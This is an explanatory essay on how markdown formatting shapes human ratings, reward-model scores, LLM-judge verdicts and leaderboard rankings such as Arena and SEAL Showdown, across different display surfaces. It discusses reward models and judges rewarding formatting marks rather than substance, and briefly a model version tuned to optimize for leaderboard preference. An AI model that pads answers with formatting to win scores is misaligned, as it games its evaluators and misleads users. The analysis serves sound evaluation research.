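# Formatting rewards and display surfaces: what raters see, what judge models read and what users get

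## How one answer reaches raters, judge models and users

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer a question with headings, bulleted lists, bold phrases and tables. The model writes this formatting as text in markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters such as #, - and **. A separate program then renders the markdown, which means it turns those characters into visible layout. A web page on a desktop computer normally renders markdown, but many other places where people now receive answers do not, so readers there get the characters themselves.

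Companies train chat models on judgments of the models' answers, and public leaderboards rank models on similar judgments. Some judges are people looking at a web page, and others are language models that receive the raw characters. These judgments influence how much formatting later models use, so it matters whether the judge and the eventual reader received the answer in the same form.

### Markdown and rendering

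The blogger John Gruber released Markdown in March 2004 as a tool for people who wrote on the web. It let them write in readable plain text, then converted the text into HTML, the code browsers use to display pages (Gruber, 2004). Dash (2026), in *How Markdown took over the world*, recalls that before Markdown, writers who wanted a link or a bold word often had to learn some HTML, and one small mistake could break the design of a whole site. Gruber used the name "Markdown" for both the formatting marks and the program that converts them. A chat model outputs only the marks, so the conversion depends on whatever software receives the answer.

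Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and the model sends back this:

```
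## Boiling an egg

- Lower the egg into boiling water.
- Start the timer **at once**.
- Cool the egg under a cold tap.

| Yolk | Minutes |
|------|---------|
| Soft | 6       |
| Firm | 10      |
```

The number signs mark a heading, each hyphen at the start of a line marks a list item, the double asterisks mark bold, and the vertical bars with their row of hyphens mark a table. A desktop web page shows the answer as a large heading, three bullets with two words in bold, and a two-column table. A phone app usually renders the formatting too, but in a narrow column, where the heading and bullets fill much of the screen and a wider table would wrap or run off the edge. A terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands, typically prints the characters as they appear above, in letters of equal width, so the table still lines up. A plain text message shows the same characters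 in letters of unequal width, so the columns no longer line up. A voice assistant reads the answer aloud, and its speech system may drop the marks, so that the listener hears "yolk minutes soft six firm ten", or may pronounce some of them.

Each of these is a display surface, the place and form in which an answer reaches someone. The raw form is still fairly readable. Gruber designed the syntax mainly to be readable unconverted, and CommonMark, a project to standardize markdown, traces its conventions to email and the old discussion network Usenet, where people already typed lists with hyphens. A reader can follow the three steps for the egg without rendering. The table is much harder to read unrendered, and a longer one with full sentences in its cells would be harder still.

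Programs that render markdown can also display the same text differently. Gruber's original description left some cases ambiguous, and by 2014 dozens of programs had settled them in different ways. CommonMark gives the example of a document that looks one way on a GitHub wiki and another way after conversion elsewhere. Writers often miss the difference at first because nothing in markdown counts as a syntax error. Tables are especially likely to display differently because they were added later. pulldown-cmark's *Tables (extension)*, which copies the relevant part of GitHub's specification with small changes, describes them as an extension that GitHub's version of markdown enables. A program without that extension can display the egg answer's heading and bullets correctly but leave the cooking times as a block of bars and hyphens.

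Model developers know that their models' answers appear on several surfaces. When OpenAI announced an update to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it grouped bullet points, code snippets and voice conversation under one heading about style. Answers also travel through an API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products, where the model's developer doesn't control the display. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as quoted in *FYI*, a post on the company's developer forum, GPT-5 by default leaves markdown out of its final answers in the API because the receiving application may not render it.

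### From one choice to a training signal

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check in the same way whether three bullets or two sentences better explain how to boil an egg. For questions like this, developers rely on preferences. A rater, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer, reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label, and training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

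A preference label holds very little information. Some rating pages ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer (early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale), but developers commonly reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. The label also leaves out the rater's reason, so a rater who liked the egg answer for its table and one who liked it because it looked as if more work had gone into it leave identical records.

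Public datasets usually don't record the surface either. LMArena (2025), a site where visitors vote between answers from two models, released a dataset of 140,000 conversations with their votes. Its description lists the winner (either model, a tie, or "both bad"), the text of both conversations, the category of the prompt, and counts of tokens and markdown elements. The key fields it lists don't include the device or screen. An analyst can use those fields to find how many bullets the winning answer had, but not whether the voter saw them on a phone or a wide monitor.

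Even the claim that raters see a rendered page needs checking case by case. HumanSignal's *Markdown*, a documentation page for labeling software, describes a component that renders headers, bold, lists, links and code on the rating page, but its list of supported features does not mention tables. A team that used it for the egg answer would want to check the page before concluding that raters preferred the table, since raters may have seen raw vertical bars instead.

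How much such details sway raters is an open question. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science" and writes that researchers have not studied the effect of subtle changes well. Dash, who worked on the blogging program Movable Type, recalls that the team made its typing box slightly taller, mostly for looks, and within a few weeks posts on sites such as Gawker had grown longer. This anecdote is about writers, not raters, and it was not an experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that the interface around a text is neutral.

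Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would choose. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To fit it, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that A wins:

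P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let A be the formatted egg answer above and B the same advice in two plain sentences. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the formatted version about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

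The reward model is then trained to minimize its average loss over the preference labels, where the loss for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, a label for the formatted answer gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for the plain answer gives a loss of 1.31. A label for the plain answer also narrows the gap between the scores much more than a label for the formatted answer widens it. If 73 of 100 raters choose the formatted answer, these effects balance when the scores differ by about 1.

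The input to the reward model, as Lambert describes it, is tokenized text, meaning the characters of the prompt and the answer cut into short pieces. It doesn't include the display the rater saw. A rater may have chosen the egg answer because the cooking times were in a tidy table. The reward model receives that table as bars and hyphens, with a label that says "chosen", and it can learn to give points for the bars and hyphens. Two 2026 papers measure this kind of bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* quantifies bold-text bias by counting double asterisks in the answer. *SteerRM* takes pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain text, and subtracts the plain version's reward from the markdown version's to get a score gap. The markdown version deserves the higher score if the user will see a rendered page and the table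 helps. But the reward model gives the same score when the user will hear the answer read aloud, unless something in the prompt indicates which case applies.

Finally, developers train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists what is compressed into that single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture and psychology and "the interface they used". The chat model can raise its score through any of these.

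### When a model does the judging

Human labels are expensive. Lambert says a small contract for them costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, and notes that many teams new to the method use no human data. One substitute is a judge model, a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers. It needs only instructions, whereas a reward model has to be trained on labels.

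The judge model in MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models, receives instructions to act impartially and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is also told not to favor an answer for its length, its position or the name of the assistant. Both answers follow as text between markers. The instructions don't mention formatting or where a user would read the answer.

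Judge models replace people in scoring models for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, and in producing preference labels for training. Lambert reports that judge models tend to do worse on tests of reward models than reward models built for the purpose, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest systems. When the labels come from a judge model, an answer's formatting can pass through all of training without anyone seeing it on a screen. The judge and the reward model both process the answer as characters, so the user may be the first person to see a table displayed or hear it read aloud.

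### Three kinds of surface mismatch

A surface mismatch occurs when someone judges an answer on one display surface and someone else uses it on another. This can happen even when the rater and the user are both people who read carefully. The rater chose the egg answer on a desktop page, and the user gets it in a terminal or through a kitchen speaker. Lambert's lecture lists a broader version of the problem as an open question, asking whether labels that people give at work apply to the people who later use the product.

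Even in the most ordinary case, a judge model and a user receive an answer in different forms, because a user at a desktop computer sees the layout while the judge model gets only the formatting marks. The judge's input is closest to what a user sees in a terminal, but the characters do not convey how tiring a long row of vertical bars is to follow by eye, let alone by ear.

Raters and judge models can also differ from each other, which matters to a team that mixes their labels or trusts a judge model because it usually agrees with people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared their preferences on 30 pairs of answers with identical content. Two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 57% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.3, and those four judges' figures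 correspond to differences between 1 and 3.5. The paper takes this as proof that the judges are biased and that markdown did not really help readers. However, sixty human choices are too few to distinguish 57% from an even split, and the comparison does not separate differences in taste from differences in what the people and models were shown. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53% of the time, so reading raw characters does not by itself produce the preference.

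A formatted answer may win for several reasons. The formatting may help the reader, who can find a cooking time faster in a table than in a sentence. It may make the answer look more thorough, whether or not it helps the reader. Or a reward model or judge model may favor a pattern of characters that it has come to associate with good answers.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If formatting wins because it helps the reader, a judge who knows that the answer will go to a terminal or a speaker should stop preferring it. If it wins by looking thorough, people should prefer it on a rendered page even when it doesn't help them understand or remember more than plain text would. If a judge model is responding to a pattern in the characters, it should keep favoring formatted answers on surfaces where no reader sees any layout. All three explanations can apply to the same answer. In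 the egg example, the table is probably useful on a desktop page, while the heading only repeats the user's question.

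## What human raters see and what they reward

### The rating page

In September 2025, Scale AI, which sells labeled data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by people's votes. The voters are contributors to Scale's labeling platform, who can use models from many developers through one chat application. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they vote voluntarily and without pay, and that they regard free access to the models as a perk.

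Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the rating page. During a conversation, the application occasionally offers a comparison, which the voter can skip before any answer appears. If the voter doesn't skip it, two answers stream in side by side, one from the model the voter was already using and one from a rival that the system picked. The page hides both models' names until the voter chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer.

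This page renders markdown, so a formatted answer about eggs can appear next to the same advice written in ordinary paragraphs. Scale AI cites this rendering to explain why its ranking formula counts markdown elements.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, works in much the same way. According to Contrary Research, a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes, and the site ignores any vote cast after it reveals the names. Rendering is less well documented. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group then running the site, uses counts of headings, lists and bold phrases but does not describe how the page displays them. The site still seems likely to render markdown, because the post treats "great markdown" as something that can win votes, and unrendered symbols probably wouldn't win them.

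Whoever sets up a labeling task chooses whether the software renders Markdown. In a sample layout from HumanSignal, the Markdown component displays the instructions, while a separate Text component holds the passage the annotator marks. If a team copied this layout to compare chat answers, its raters would see formatted instructions but might see unrendered answers. Developers' own raters may also work on pages unlike any of these, so leaderboard votes are only a guide to the labels used in training.

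Neither Scale AI's published figures on voters nor Arena's public vote data includes the devices voters used. Scale AI breaks its voters down by continent, education, age and language. Their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have attended college. According to Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, the company can also verify country and profession. On a phone, two answers would have to share a narrow screen or sit one above the other, which might change how voters feel about formatting.

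Even the position of an answer can influence votes. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described a bias toward the answer on the left in votes from ordinary chats. Arena corrected for it by adding a term to its ranking formula, as it does for formatting.

### How style control works

A leaderboard that only counts wins gives a model credit for its formatting along with everything else. Style control tries to separate the two. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength β for each model where a reward model would have a score for each answer, and adds a term for style:

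P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·φ)

Here φ is a list of the differences between the two answers, such as A's length compared with B's, and γ is a list of weights, one for each difference. The dot product multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results. Analysts fit the β and γ values together, choosing the ones that best predict the votes.

The weights come from variation between answers. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B when A's answer has more lists, and 50% when both answers have the same number. If other pairs of models show the same pattern, the fit attributes the extra wins to lists and treats A and B as equally strong. Each β then estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting.

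For each feature in φ, LMSYS calculated (A − B) / (A + B) instead of using raw counts, then normalized the result so that the weights for different features could be compared. Dividing by A + B makes differences proportional, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before normalizing) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02 before normalizing).

LMSYS fitted the formula three times in 2024, once with length alone, once with markdown alone and once with both. Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted it again for the same site in April 2025, adding emoji and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

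| Feature | 2024, length only | 2024, markdown only | 2024, both | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

The weights can be converted into win rates if normalizing here means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does. Between two equally strong models in 2025, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other should win about 56% of the time, rather than 50%. The same lead in headers should raise the win rate to only 50.7%, and that lead in each of headers, lists and bold should raise it to 51.6%.

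The 2024 columns help explain why length outweighs markdown. When LMSYS controlled for markdown alone, the three markdown weights added up to 0.211. When it also controlled for length, they added up to 0.074, about a third as much, while the weight for length hardly changed. This would happen if formatted answers are usually longer and voters were responding mostly to length, or to something that comes with it. LMSYS's example is step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. For this reason it called the analysis observational, and it hoped to follow up with randomized trials.

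The scaling may also hide some of the effect of heavy formatting. If one answer has no headers, (A − B) / (A + B) equals 1 whether the other has one header or twenty. The formula can therefore show that voters prefer some formatting to none, but it's poor at showing whether they prefer a lot to a little when the rival answer is plain, so a small weight doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to twenty headers.

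Averages also hide large effects on particular models. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, ranked 16th on Arena before any adjustment. It rose to 14th after controlling for length, 8th after controlling for markdown, and 10th after controlling for both. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 8th with the length control alone and to 11th with the markdown control alone. For these two models, the markdown adjustment made more difference than the length adjustment, even though length has by far the larger weight.

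Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, gives no newer weights for formatting, but it suggests that the weights depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers and ordinary chat differently, and it turned style control off by default on the search leaderboard while it studied why.

The most recent figures come from Showdown's voice leaderboards. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a markdown weight of 0.31 when people speak a question and read two written answers, and they call markdown the strongest confound in that setting. The weight is 0.07 when people hear the answers with a transcript on the screen. Gosai and colleagues don't state how they scaled their features, so the 0.31 weight, though about ten times Arena's, doesn't show that Showdown's readers care ten times as much about markdown.

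Any such weight is also an average over the people who happened to vote. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 108,000 Showdown comparisons and found that voters' professions affected which models they preferred, even after controlling for style and prompt topic. But they tested preferences among models, so their result doesn't show whether lawyers, for instance, want fewer bullets than engineers do.

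### The case of o3 and o4-mini

Showdown also produced something close to an accidental experiment, because two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently use markdown when Scale called them through the API. Scale chose to show their output unchanged rather than prompt them to format it. Plain output suits software that can't render markdown, but Showdown's page could render it, so voters often compared plain paragraphs from o3 with formatted answers from its rivals.

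Before any style control, o3 ranked 9th and o4-mini 12th of 13 models on Showdown. A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning those ahead by enough that their margins of error don't overlap with its own. When Scale AI controlled for markdown alone, the number of models clearly ahead of o3 fell from eight to four, so o3 rose to 5th. The same control improved o4-mini's score but left it in 12th place.

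Showdown's full set of controls, which covers markdown, length and loading time, put o3 back in 9th place. Controlling for length alone moved o3 down to 10th, and controlling for loading time alone moved it down to 11th. Showdown's voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to arrive. The loading-time control removes the advantage this gave to reasoning models such as o3, which are slower because they do extra work before they answer. o3's unchanged rank under the full set is probably the result of corrections that moved it in opposite directions, so it is weak evidence that formatting made no difference.

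The markdown-only figure is a better estimate of where o3 would have ranked if it had formatted its answers like its rivals, because the length and speed of its answers would have stayed the same. But 5th place is probably too high, because controlling for markdown alone may well have removed much of the effect of length on Showdown, as it did on Arena.

Later data point the same way as the markdown-only figure. In Scale AI's November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* update, which listed 22 models and settings, o3 ranked 17th without style control and 11th with it, and o4-mini rose from 20th to 17th. In March 2026, Gosai and colleagues found a similar case among the voice models whose answers people read. Style control raised the score of OpenAI's GPT Realtime from 875 to 926, mostly because of markdown, and they concluded that its content was competitive but its presentation was plainer than its peers'.

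Several other explanations could account for o3's low rank on Showdown, but brevity doesn't seem to be one of them. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one beside it wins only 20% of the time, so if brevity were the cause, controlling for length should have raised o3's rank, but o3 dropped one place.

Tone is harder to rule out because Showdown's formula doesn't include it. On Arena, Chen and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each model's answers, and neutral answers beat very positive ones only 36% of the time. They also found that tone overlaps with length and formatting. When they removed those features from the formula, the weight for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419. If o3's answers on Showdown were flat in tone as well as plain in layout, the markdown control could have given o3 back some votes that it lost because of tone. Scale doesn't report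 the tone of o3's answers.

This matters beyond o3 because developers can tune a model for what voters like. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

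Voters may simply have found o3's answers worse. GPT-5 provides a partial check. Its reasoning version did well on tests of ability, but at its default medium effort it ranked only 18th in the November list, or 19th with style control. GPT-5 also omits markdown from its API answers by default, so it may have had the same handicap as o3. Scale AI examined reasoning effort, coding questions and the voting setting, but did not discuss missing markdown as a cause.

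Some of Scale's numbers fit that explanation. It asked annotators to write prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models. Excluding ties, GPT-5 won 25% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26% against Claude Opus 4.1, but 45% against o3 and 53% against o4-mini, whose answers were often unformatted too. However, it also won 46% against Llama 4 Maverick, which Scale did not single out for formatting problems, so GPT-5 may just have done better against weaker opponents. Each figure is based on 55 to 82 votes.

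With style control, GPT-5 ranked lower the harder it reasoned, placing 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Missing formatting also can't easily explain this drop. Voters seem to have disliked something else about these answers, and o3's answers may have shared it. Plain text probably lost o3 some votes, but how many is uncertain.

The direct test would be to ask o3 for markdown and collect the votes again. Scale AI acknowledged the formatting problem in its 2025 report and planned more analysis, but there is little sign that it has changed the setup since. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology*, a 2026 web page, refers readers to the same report and mentions no change. By late October 2026, the Scale Labs blog menu no longer listed Showdown.

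### Do voters reward readability?

When voters choose a formatted answer, it may usually be the more useful one. If so, o3 deserved to lose votes on Showdown, because its plain answers were harder to use there. Showdown's setup supports this view somewhat, since voters mostly ask their own questions and continue the conversation from the answer they choose, which gives them a reason to pick one that serves them.

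In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had raters at Google compare results with and without markdown for 92 prompts from Arena, with two raters judging each pair. The raters preferred the markdown version 81.1% of the time and the version without markdown 1.1% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. On 100 prompts from people seeking information, they preferred markdown 84.0% of the time and no markdown 13.5% of the time. Leviathan and colleagues regard markdown as much easier to take in than raw text.

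These results are far from the 57% preference for markdown that *Judging the Judges* found when the content was identical. That study's small sample alone can't explain so large a gap. One possible reason is that the two versions Leviathan and colleagues compared had different wording. They describe the plain version only as a language model's output without markdown, which could mean the same words with the marks removed or a separately written answer. If the answers differed in content, the 81.1% measures more than formatting.

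The same raters preferred a custom web page, with images and interactive features, to the markdown answer by 82.8% to 13.9%. Each step up in design may have made the material easier to use, but raters may also have chosen whatever looked as if more work went into it. The study didn't test whether they found facts faster or remembered more of them.

Showdown voters tended to prefer the slower answer, although waiting doesn't make an answer easier to read. Scale AI suggests that they may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, or that the formula may omit something else slow answers have in common, such as better reasoning. Both possibilities weaken the argument that voters prefer markdown because it makes answers easier to read. If voters reward signs of effort, they may count a long row of headings as one. If the formula overstates the effect of waiting because it omits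 some other quality, it may overstate the effect of markdown for the same reason.

The markdown weight drops from 0.31 for written answers to 0.07 for spoken ones, but this does not show whether formatting wins votes by helping readers or by making answers look thorough. Either effect should be weaker when people mainly listen, since they pay less attention to the screen.

Votes from a single rendered page can show that people prefer formatted answers there and, with enough data, whether they still do when the answers are equally long. Votes alone can't show whether formatting makes an answer more useful or just better looking. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the wording fixed, vary the layout, and measure how quickly and accurately people use each answer as well as which one they like.

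Even if every vote for formatting on Showdown reflected a real benefit, only readers of a rendered page would get it. For them, o3's original 9th place would be the fairer ranking, because its answers would have been harder to use. A ranking that gives no credit for layout would better serve someone who reads o3's answers in a terminal. Even the markdown-controlled ranking only equalizes formatting and doesn't penalize stray symbols on the screen.

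## What judge models read in place of a page

A judge model that compares the formatted egg answer with a plain one receives both as tokens, with number signs and vertical bars in place of the heading and table. A person looking at the rendered table sees that "10" is under "Minutes", while a judge has to match the second entry in a row with the second entry in the header row. Current models can do this easily with a small table. But the tokens don't show how large the heading is, how much of the screen the list fills or whether the table runs off the edge of a phone, so a judge can only guess at these from its training.

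Some researchers use text-only judges even when the task involves images. *Loud and Clear* (2026), which studies question answering over documents with visual content, uses gpt-5.6-sol as its judge. The judge gets the question, a reference answer and the model's answer as text, without the document images. Its instructions are to judge meaning rather than "wording, structure, format, or length". A reference answer makes that instruction easier to follow, because the judge can check whether the two answers agree. A judge comparing two correct answers about boiling an egg has to choose on some basis other than correctness, and formatting is an obvious difference between them.

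### Why raw markdown might win

A judge could favor markdown because it has processed many careful technical answers with headings and learned to associate such formatting with good writing. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *RM-Bench* that much training text from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow is in markdown.

A judge model could also have picked up the preference for formatting from human labels, as a reward model can. Or the formatting characters may themselves be useful, since a list puts each step on its own line even when it isn't rendered, which may make the steps easier for a judge to check.

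Researchers have tested the idea that models copy their labels mostly on reward models, which they can retrain on labels they can inspect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, the training data for several widely used open reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. Some of those answers may have won for their content, but a model fitted to the labels can still learn to give points for list markers.

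In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the same collection and tested it on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness. Each RM-Bench question has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the markdown from the original answer to make the plain-text version, then summarize that to make the concise one. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the plainer style in the three "Hard" ones, and the same style as the incorrect answer in the other three.

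The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained chose the correct answer in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is below chance. They then estimated how each training pair had influenced these results, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on Hard and fell to 73.6% on Easy, while overall accuracy barely changed. Since only the weights of the training pairs changed, much of the model's reliance on style must have come from the labels. The gain may not be as large on other tests, because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights.

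It is harder to say how much of that reliance is on markdown. Two of the three Hard comparisons pair a concise correct answer with a detailed incorrect one, so a model that favors long answers would fail them too. The third pairs a correct plain-text answer with an incorrect markdown one, but their lengths also differ. In the safety questions, the correct plain-text answers average 172 tokens and the incorrect markdown answers average 438, a difference far too large for markdown symbols to explain.

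The lengths are closest in the code questions, at 628 and 658 tokens for the same comparison. The top-ranked model in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in only 30.7% of Hard code comparisons. That figure includes the concise answers, but they too are closer in length to the detailed ones than in the other subjects. Length is therefore a less convincing explanation for the whole effect, although a small difference may still sway a model when the error in the code is subtle.

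Among the 20 highest-ranked models, only SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct tended to favor the shorter or plainer answer, judging by its scores of 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy.

Outside researchers cannot inspect the training data or change the weights of prompted judges such as Gemini and Claude, but they could test whether visible layout matters by keeping the line breaks and removing the markdown symbols. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* already counts paragraph breaks separately from bold text in reward models. The main experiment on prompted judges compares markdown with prose, which changes both the line breaks and the symbols.

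### Five judges and fifty pairs of answers

Sadman Kabir Soumik, an independent researcher, ran that experiment for *Judging the Judges*. It uses 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of each answer with the same content, one in markdown and one in prose. The judge could choose either version or declare a tie, and Soumik counts a tie as the unbiased verdict.

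The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no overall preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper reported scores of 0.76 to 0.92 for all five judges, but it always placed the markdown answer first. Soumik later added the same pairs in reverse order and averaged the results. GPT-4o's score fell the most, from at least 0.76 to 0.10.

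Answer order probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The earlier version tested a method that asks the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and records a tie when the two verdicts disagree. If neither verdict is a tie, this gives the same score as averaging the two orders. The method lowered the average for four of the judges from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the same four average only 0.49 in the revised version. Soumik accessed some models, including GPT-4o, through names that can point to different versions over time, so the judges may have changed. The two Gemini models and Claude clearly preferred markdown, but the scores aren't stable to two decimal places.

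The scores also depend on the subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both scored +1.00, meaning they chose markdown every time. On creative writing, they scored +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45) and slightly preferred it for coding (−0.15). Each of these figures comes from only 20 comparisons.

Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real benefit, because headings, lists and code blocks suit technical answers better than stories. But a judge that had only learned where markdown usually appears would show the same pattern, since technical documents often have headings and short stories rarely do. Varying the display surface would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

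Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the average bias score by 0.14. A combined method, which added a scoring rubric and swapped the order of the answers, reduced it from 0.84 to 0.58. The earlier version, which produced these results, always put markdown first, so part of the combined method's reduction comes from removing the effect of order. At a score of 0.58, a judge that never declared a tie would still choose markdown 79% of the time.

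On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the combined method also raised two judges' agreement with human labels, by about 11 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-4o. The human labelers may have liked formatting too, so closer agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean less formatting bias.

### People and judges on the same pairs

A judge's preference for markdown counts as a bias only if it exceeds the benefit readers get from the formatting. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each picked the answer they would prefer to read and use in 30 of the 50 pairs. One chose markdown for 19 pairs and the other for 15, which gives the 57% average. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded the responses of a third person, who had chosen the first answer every time.

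| Who chose | Markdown | Prose | Tie | Markdown, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 57% |

The last column is a fairer comparison because neither person declared a tie. Llama almost always chose markdown when it chose a side. It looks like the mildest of the four judges that favored markdown only because it called about a quarter of the pairs ties. GPT-4o matched the two people exactly.

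Soumik gives the human figure a margin of about 13 percentage points, treating all 60 choices as independent. Counting each pair once is more cautious and gives a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 30), or about 0.09, and a 95% margin of about 18 points, for a range of 39% to 75%. The narrower margin is defensible because the two people agreed so little that their choices were nearly independent. Neither margin covers the larger uncertainty about whether two people, one of them the author, have the same tastes as other readers.

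The order of the answers may have affected the judges more than the people. The people saw the answers in random order, but the appendix doesn't give the order for the judges' verdicts on these 30 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on them give a score of +0.94, well above its +0.76 for all 50 pairs in both orders. That could be because the markdown answers came first, or because these 30 pairs suited markdown better than the other 20.

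According to the appendix, the human raters saw rendered headers, bullets and bold, "exactly matching what the LLM judges saw at inference time". This can't be literally true if the judges received text, as they apparently did. The paper describes sending each judge a question and two answers through an API and mentions no page images. It also estimates GPT-4o's usage at one token per four characters, a rule for text.

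Rendering should make markdown more appealing, so people shown the raw characters, as the judges were, would probably have chosen it less than 57% of the time, which would have widened the gap. The existing comparison is the relevant one for a developer whose users read rendered answers, and it suggests that four of the five judges overvalue markdown. It can't show whether those judges would still overvalue it if given the rendered page.

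### When people like lists as much as models do

The two people in Soumik's study had only a weak preference for markdown. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger human preference for structure, which in their study mostly means lists. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to make it more structured. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to make it less structured, so that both versions in each pair had been through a rewrite. Three paid participants compared each pair, and the majority decided. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

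For structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% to 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. A low rate was almost guaranteed for structure. If people and a model each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time without considering the question, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The models had learned that people usually like structure, but the low rate is little evidence that they had learned when people would prefer prose.

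Majority voting explains part of the difference from Soumik's 57%. If each participant independently chose structure 80% of the time, the majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. The instructions may also have contributed by telling participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. When asked for more structure, GPT-4o may have organized the ideas better as well as adding list markers. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't say whether participants saw rendered markdown or raw characters, so we can't tell from the result how much the display contributed.

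The appendix lists the same instruction for producing the less structured version as for the flattery test, which is for GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error, because people would be unlikely to show such a strong preference if both answers had kept their lists, but it leaves the real instruction unknown.

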